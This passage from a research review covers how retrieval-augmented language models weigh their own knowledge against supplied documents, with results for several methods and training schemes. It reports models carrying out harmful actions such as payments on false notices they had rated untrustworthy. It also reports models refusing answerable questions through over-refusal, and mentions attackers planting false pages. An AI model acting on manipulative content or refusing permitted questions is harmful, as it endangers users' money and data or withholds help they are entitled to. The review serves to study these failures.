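Pham Van and Tran argue that a conflict between a model's memory and a document doesn't show which of them is wrong. They tested this with GRACE, a set of questions about facts in the Wikidata database. Each question appears in four versions: with the right facts, with a necessary fact missing, with a wrong answer in place of the right one, and with both answers present.

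AdaCAD, one of the tested methods, strengthens a document's influence by a weight proportional to how much the document changes the model's next-token probabilities. When the document was wrong, this weight averaged 0.375 on questions that Llama could answer without a document and 0.367 on questions that it could not, so the size of the change did not indicate whether the model's own answer was right. On questions that Llama could answer without a document, a wrong document led to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD. The rate was 19.9% with an ordinary prompt, because the model usually declined to answer.

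They also point out that a fixed rule can't suit every collection of documents. Qwen3.5-35B with an ordinary prompt scored 70.5 when contexts were right and −63.9 when they were wrong. With Astute RAG, which relies more on the model's memory, it scored 40.1 and −8.4. By the earlier break-even formula, the ordinary prompt is better only if more than about 65% of contexts are right.

### Learned confidence and an adjustable prior

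The method they propose leaves the language model unchanged and adds two small trained components. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes up to eight notes about what it knows, and marks whether each confirms, contradicts or adds to the retrieved facts. It does this six times, and the method counts how many runs produced each note.
2. A small network estimates the probability that each note is true and attaches a hedge, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly".
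3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the hedged notes. It reports separately what the context says and what it knows, then gives its conclusion.
4. A second component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the answers that come from the context for how reliable the user expects the documents to be, and gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 50%. Otherwise it declines.

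The network in the second step distinguished true notes from false ones with an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84, while asking the model whether a note was true gave only 0.60 to 0.65. With the learned hedges, 2% to 3% of all notes were false but worded confidently, compared with 20% to 28% if every note had the confident wording. The hedges also depend on relevance, so a note with an even chance of being true counts as 67% confident if it bears directly on the answer and 20% if it is peripheral.

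The adjustment in the last step treats the expected reliability of the documents as a prior, the probability that a context is right before the model examines it. The selector learned from data in which 25% of contexts were right. For a new value π, it shifts the log-odds of each answer from the context:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π ÷ (1 − π)) − log(0.25 ÷ 0.75)

If the selector first gives the document's answer a probability of 40%, setting π to 75% raises that probability to 86%, and setting π to 10% lowers it to 18%. This is the calculation from the earlier Bayes example, with the user supplying the source's reliability.

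The table shows scores on GRACE with π set to 25%. "Overall" covers all four versions of the context.

| Method | Qwen: overall | Right context | Wrong context | Llama: overall | Right context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 22.6 | 70.5 | −63.9 | 27.5 | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| Astute RAG | 21.7 | 40.1 | −8.4 | 10.1 | 21.5 | −8.9 |
| AdaCAD | – | – | – | 15.0 | 66.8 | −61.5 |
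| TCR | – | – | – | 17.0 | 56.7 | −41.5 |
| Notes and prior | 45.3 | 64.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 57.6 | −4.1 |

TCR did worse than an ordinary prompt in this test. Its published code came without trained weights or training data, so Pham Van and Tran retrained it on data they generated and fixed three faults in the code. The original version might have done better.

The new method made the models resist wrong contexts more often, without simply making them ignore all context. On questions they could answer alone, the resistance rate after a wrong context rose from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. The published figures also imply that Llama, when given a right context, correctly answered about 53% of the questions it couldn't answer alone, compared with 51% under the ordinary prompt. Qwen's score on right contexts fell by about six points.

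Most of the improvement came from having the model write notes on what it knew in a separate step. Without the notes, the overall score fell by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. When every note had the same confident wording, the score fell by 7.1 and 9.3 points, respectively, so learned confidence also helped, but less than the notes themselves.

### Where the prior stops helping

The benefit shrinks as documents become more reliable. Pham Van and Tran mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions, set π to the true share, and compared their method with the best alternative for each mixture. With Qwen, the lead was 21.3 points when half of the contexts were right, 3.5 points at 90% and 1.5 points at 99%. With Llama, it was 4.4 points at 50% and no longer statistically significant at 75%. A company with well-kept files would therefore gain little, and each question would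 take about 12 calls to the model and five or six seconds, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for an ordinary prompt.

The learned confidence also transferred poorly to new material. On ClashEval, whose documents are prose rather than lists of facts, the selector with Llama gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. The method still scored 11.1 points higher than an ordinary prompt, but its score of −29.1 was far below the −9.5 of a method that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions. Setting π to the true share of unaltered documents barely improved the selector's calibration (the agreement between its confidence and how often it was right). The network that rates the notes must also be retrained for each new language model.

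Qwen's own answers to questions about housing law were wrong 60% of the time, so its notes were little help. The method scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. Raising π to 99% closed most of the gap, but a user would have to know beforehand that the documents were that reliable.

A prior describes a whole collection, so it can't identify a bad document within it. If 99% of a company's files are accurate and an attacker plants one false page on a particular question, π = 99% is right on average but far too high for that question. The method then has to rely on the model's notes, and a high prior makes them less likely to outweigh the false page.

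## Training models to tell good documents from bad

Developers can also train a model on examples of good and bad documents, so that it needs no special prompt or extra calls when it answers. As with prompts, the risk is that the model lowers its flip rate just by learning to distrust everything it reads.

### Right, wrong and conflicting claims

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions from CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the two tests they had used to compare users with documents. They tried a standard training set, which contained only questions and their answers, and a mixture. In the mixture, 30% of the examples had no added claim, 30% had only right claims, 20% had only wrong ones, and 20% had one of each. The claims came from a user, a document or both.

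| Model and training | No claim | Right claims | Wrong claims | One of each | Resistance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 66.1% | 96.7% | 10.7% | 59.9% | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 76.1% | 96.7% | 21.4% | 66.5% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixture | 74.6% | 89.6% | 51.7% | 73.7% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 54.1% | 93.6% | 16.1% | 59.6% | 0.25 | 0.86 |
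| Llama-3-8B, standard | 64.0% | 90.4% | 27.3% | 65.0% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, mixture | 63.5% | 85.8% | 44.3% | 67.2% | 0.59 | 0.65 |

After training on the mixture, Qwen failed to adopt 35% of the right claims that could have corrected it, up from 8% before training. Li and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe the result as better discrimination between helpful and harmful information and say that the models remained very willing to accept corrections. Both models now count as "selective", but the threshold for that label is low.

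Training on the mixture made the models more selective, not just more likely to ignore claims. If the standard-trained Qwen ignored 52% of claims at random, its resistance rate would rise from 31% to 67%, the same as with the mixture, but its correction rate would fall from 88% to 42%. The mixture-trained Qwen's actual correction rate was 65%. The same calculation for Llama gives a correction rate of 52%, compared with an actual 65%.

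This selectivity must come from comparing the claimed answer with what the models already knew. They couldn't judge the source, because Li and colleagues worded true and false claims identically apart from the answer. The models may have learned only to keep the answers they were surest of, as a fixed confidence rule does.

The training mixture may also have taught the models that claims are often false. When all the claims in a training example agreed, they were wrong 40% of the time, and a model that learned this proportion would be right to rely less on claims. A developer who expects fewer errors could presumably include fewer false claims in the training set, but Li and colleagues tested only one mixture.

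### When the trade pays

Training on the mixture improves overall accuracy only if enough of the claims are wrong. For Qwen, it lowers accuracy by 7.15 points when claims are right (96.71% to 89.56%) and raises it by 40.93 points when they are wrong (10.72% to 51.65%). By the earlier break-even formula, the trained model is more accurate when more than 7.15 ÷ (7.15 + 40.93), or about 15%, of claims are wrong. The standard-trained model is a fairer comparison because it had also practised on this kind of question. It scored 96.66% when claims were right and 21.38% when they were wrong, which raises the break-even share to about 19%. For Llama, the break-even share is about 22% against the untrained model and 21% against standard training. The table shows Qwen's overall accuracy for three shares of wrong claims.

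| Share of claims that are wrong | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Standard | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 87.7% |
| 15% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| 30% | 70.9% | 74.1% | 78.2% |

This calculation assumes that the claims supplied with each question are all right or all wrong, that wrong claims are equally common on easy and hard questions, and that every mistake is equally harmful. If some questions came with conflicting claims, the break-even share would be lower, because the mixture did best on those. But the false claims always gave the wrong answer the model was most likely to choose. Ordinary errors would probably mislead the untrained model less often, so training would help less. The test questions also came from the same two collections as the training questions, and the claims were a sentence long, so the percentages may not apply to a system that retrieves whole pages.

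### Does resistance have to cost corrections?

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, showed that training only on examples with misleading text can cause problems. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions: one with no added context, one with a misleading hint, one with a correct hint, and one with irrelevant text. They then used preference optimisation to make models favour a correct response over the wrong one they had given after a misleading hint. One version of the training used only prompts with misleading hints, while another, called SCOPE, used all four kinds of prompt equally.

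| Llama-3.2-3B | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 78.4% |
| Misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 79.4% |

After training on misleading hints alone, Llama answered 56.4% of questions correctly when the hint was correct, 14.5 points lower than with no hint. It had apparently learned to reject whatever answer the text suggested. On a test with only misleading hints, this model would have scored about as well as the one trained with SCOPE. Wan and colleagues likewise tested warnings about deceptive intent only on false claims, so their results don't show whether the warnings also make models reject true ones.

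SCOPE avoided this problem. The accuracies with and without a correct hint put a lower limit on the correction rate, which fell only slightly, from 30% to 29% for Llama and from 65% to 62% for Qwen3-4B. Resistance rose by 11 points for Llama and 19 for Qwen. This is better evidence of discernment than Li and colleagues' result, but a warning in the prompt, without any training, produced nearly as much resistance: 78.4% for Llama and 81.7% for Qwen, one or two points below SCOPE.

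Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, report an improvement with both right and wrong documents. In their method, TRACE, the model being trained first answers each question in a debate with a stronger model that criticises its answers. The training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong answers from the debate less probable. In simplified form, the quantity it minimises is

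loss = −log P(right answer) − λ × log(1 − P(wrong answer))

where λ sets how strongly to suppress the wrong answer. The debate takes place only during training. Averaged over three sets of questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 68.8% to 89.6% with right documents and from 10.9% to 41.4% with wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 74.8% and 22.6%.

The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but the untrained model had a lot of room to improve. It answered only 69% of questions correctly when given a correct document, while Li and colleagues' Qwen model started at 97% when given correct claims. The scoring also required an exact match, so "First" was marked wrong if the full answer was "First Lady of the United States". TRACE includes separate training to complete such answers. Removing that training lowered the overall average by 4.1 points, compared with 2.8 points for removing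 the debate.

Better resistance can't explain all of the gain with wrong documents either. The trained model scored 41.4% with them, but perfect resistance would only have brought the untrained model back to the 28.0% it scored without any document. The training must also have taught the model some answers, or how to phrase them, unless the wrong documents contained useful clues. Testing the trained model without documents would help separate these explanations.

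Other results are less encouraging. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) used 800 clinical questions to test whether models would accept valid corrective evidence and hold firm under pressure without evidence. Models optimised to hold firm could become harder to correct. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* describes training six models to resist persuasion by identifying rhetorical tactics, with 400 examples for each. The results were very uneven, and for two of the models an instruction in the prompt worked better than training. Some conflict between accepting corrections and resisting pressure is unsurprising, since Shapira and colleagues found that deference to users and useful updating rely on some of the same weights.

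### Rules that apply and rules that don't

Li, Liu and colleagues designed Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), a training method that teaches a model to decide whether the rule behind a set of examples has authority over the question. It accompanies FakeContext-Bench, their test of false rules with worked examples.

In one pair of training prompts, the model must count how often the letter "a" appears in a sentence. The first prompt gives correctly counted examples and says that the same rule applies to the question. The second describes a user's private proposal to add one to every count, and its examples all follow that proposal. The prompt also says that the proposal has not replaced ordinary counting, and asks for an ordinary count. The right answer to both prompts is 6, although following the second prompt's examples would give 7.

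J-ICL combines three kinds of training data:

loss = (1 − a − b) × L₁ + a × L₂ + b × L₃

L₁ is the loss on ordinary prompts whose examples apply to the question. L₂ is the loss on pairs like the one above, and L₃ is the loss on pairs in which neither rule applies but the false rule, the examples or the wording differ. The weights a and b change gradually during training. The model learns only from the final answer and never receives a label for whether the rule applies.

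The models could still learn from examples after this training. The scores below are for ICLEval, a standard test of that ability, and for FakeContext-Bench's Reality Rate. MetaICL is an earlier training method that assumes the examples always apply.

| Model | ICLEval: untrained → J-ICL | Reality Rate: untrained | MetaICL | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% → 73.1% | 27.7% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
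| Qwen3-8B | 69.7% → 76.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% → 78.4% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% → 69.3% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 43.3% |

J-ICL improved ICLEval scores by 5 to 6 points on all four models. It also raised the Reality Rate on three of the four models, though all of them still followed the false rule more often than the real one. When the prompts with inapplicable rules were left out of training, the Reality Rate of Qwen3-8B fell to 17.3%, lower than before training.

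A model could have learned a shortcut, such as rejecting any rule described as "private". To test for this, Li, Liu and colleagues described the same rule as either private or official and stated each time that it applied to the question. The trained Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to both versions 96.8% of the time, so it does not seem to rely on those words.

The method teaches a narrower skill than recognising a false document, because the training prompts usually make clear which rule applies, but in FakeContext-Bench the user may insist that the false theory describes the real world. This difference could be why the gains are modest. The paired prompts also don't teach a model to accept a surprising but true document, such as the report that Spain had beaten Argentina, because the ordinary answer to them is always right.

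### Notices that ask for an action

A model can recognise an unreliable document and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, each matched with a genuine one. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools, such as one for sending a payment. Even when the models had rated a false notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the time.

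Harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average when the models were not asked for a rating first, so a test that includes this step will make models look safer than they are in ordinary use. Rewriting the notices to look more like scams lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

A warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also made models less likely to act on genuine notices. The warning cut the share of false notices Gemini acted on from 29% to 7%, and the share of genuine ones from 89% to 48%. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the warning would reduce Gemini's overall errors only when more than about 65% of notices were false.

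Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices and to take the action requested in 249 genuine ones. They trained a control version on only the genuine notices. They tested all the models on 204 real scam messages and fact-checked false claims, adapted to the simulated tools, and on 203 genuine requests.

| Model and test | Acted on false content: untrained | Control | Trained | Completed genuine requests: untrained | Trained |
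|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

The reductions of 70 points for Llama and 83 for Gemma are relative to the control models, which the training had made more compliant than the original models. Compared with the original models, the reductions are 50 and 71 points. Without the rating, they are 21 and 50 points, and Llama's results varied too much between three training runs to establish a reliable benefit over the control.

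Mistakes are seldom equally costly in this setting, since a payment to a criminal usually does more harm than a missed calendar entry. If a harmful action costs *k* times as much as a missed genuine one, the break-even share of false notices is

a ÷ (a + k × b)

where *a* is the loss on genuine requests and *b* the reduction in harmful actions. With the rating first, Gemma's training loses 13.6 points on genuine requests and prevents 71.3 points of harmful actions. It pays off when more than 16% of notices are false if the costs are equal, but when only 2% are false if a harmful action costs ten times as much. Kanaan and colleagues used the same tools in training and testing and did not check the models' general abilities, so these figures may not hold in a different system.

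### Training a model to decline

A model that can't tell whether to trust a document could decline to answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that irrelevant documents made models do this too often, even on questions they could answer alone. They measured this as

over-refusal rate = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions

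where a question is answerable if the model usually gets it right without documents.

Two ways of training models to refuse have been compared, R-tuning and in-context fine-tuning. R-tuning finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them, with no documents in the prompt. In-context fine-tuning includes documents in the training prompts. In one version, all the documents are irrelevant, and the model is trained to give the right answer if it knows it and to refuse otherwise. Other versions include a useful document, and the model is always trained to give the right answer.

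The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B with ten passages in the prompt. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: right | Wrong | Over-refusal rate | One useful passage, nine irrelevant: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 53% | 36% | 86% |
| R-tuning | 8% | 20% | 68% | 79% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 33% | 24% | 27% | 64% |
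| In-context, useful passages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 83% |
| In-context, both kinds of prompt | 41% | 53% | 2% | 83% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal, probably because it taught the model to refuse without showing it how to handle documents. In-context fine-tuning reduced over-refusal, but the versions with the largest reductions hardly ever refused. When no passage was useful, those versions answered more than half of the questions wrongly.

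Training with only irrelevant passages made the model worse at using helpful ones, though it otherwise looks like a good compromise. When given a useful passage, the model answered 64% of questions correctly, 22 points fewer than the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues' overall accuracy score understates this loss because it counts a refusal as correct if the model couldn't answer without documents, even when a passage contains the answer. They acknowledge that the refusal scores in this condition should be interpreted with caution.

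They also tried a method that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to decide whether to answer from memory, answer from the documents or decline. Combined with training on irrelevant passages, this method reduced over-refusal to 18% when no passage was useful.

None of these experiments used false passages. A model trained to refuse when its documents are unhelpful might still accept a fluent false passage, such as the one about London, because unlike irrelevant text, it supplies an answer that looks complete.

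### Training a model to follow its documents

Some researchers want models to defer more to retrieved text. If a model answers from an old version of the tax code that it learned in training when the new version is in its prompt, retrieval has not served its main purpose. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of error by weakening the model's memory.

They first compared Llama-3-8B's internal activity when it followed an accurate document and when it contradicted one. The main difference was in the feed-forward networks of layers 20 to 29. These networks store much of what a model has memorised, and they were more active when the model contradicted the document. ParamMute switches off eight of them and then trains the model to use the document. Part of the training minimises

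loss = max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, document) + log P(answer | question))

The loss reaches zero only when the document makes the right answer more probable by a margin of at least γ. This rewards the model for depending on the document, and the model can also reduce the loss by making the right answer less probable when there is no document.

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on questions where the document was accurate and the model's own answer contradicted it. The share of answers that matched the document rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share that matched the model's memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share that matched the document to 67.8%. The method's training alone, without switching off any networks, raised it to 69.47%, almost the same as the full method, so most of the benefit came from the training. Switching off the networks mainly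 reduced the remaining answers from memory.

They also used ConFiQA, a collection with deliberately false passages, and counted an answer as a success if it agreed with the passage. On its single-step questions, the success rate rose from 26% to 81%. TRACE's tests with wrong documents come from the same collection but count agreement with the false passage as an error. A developer who chooses a model by its ConFiQA score therefore needs to know whether agreement with false passages was counted as a success or an error.

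Closer adherence makes sense when the operator controls the documents and they are more reliable than the model's memory, as with a company's current policies, a hospital's treatment protocols or a recently amended law. It also makes sense when the user wants to know what a text says, as with a contract or a novel. The drawback is that the model is less able to answer from memory if the search fails. After ParamMute's training, the model assigned extremely low probabilities to the right answers to the test questions when it had no document, although it had already been getting these questions wrong before the training.

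Training for resistance is easier to justify when strangers can write the documents, as with open web search, forums and incoming email, especially if the model can spend money or reveal private data. The developer still needs to test the model with true documents, because most web pages are not attacks. Training to decline suits medical or legal questions where a wrong answer would do more harm than a referral to a person. If a system searches both internal files and the open web, no single level of trust suits all its documents. The developer could train the model on examples that label each document's origin, as long as outsiders can't forge the labels.
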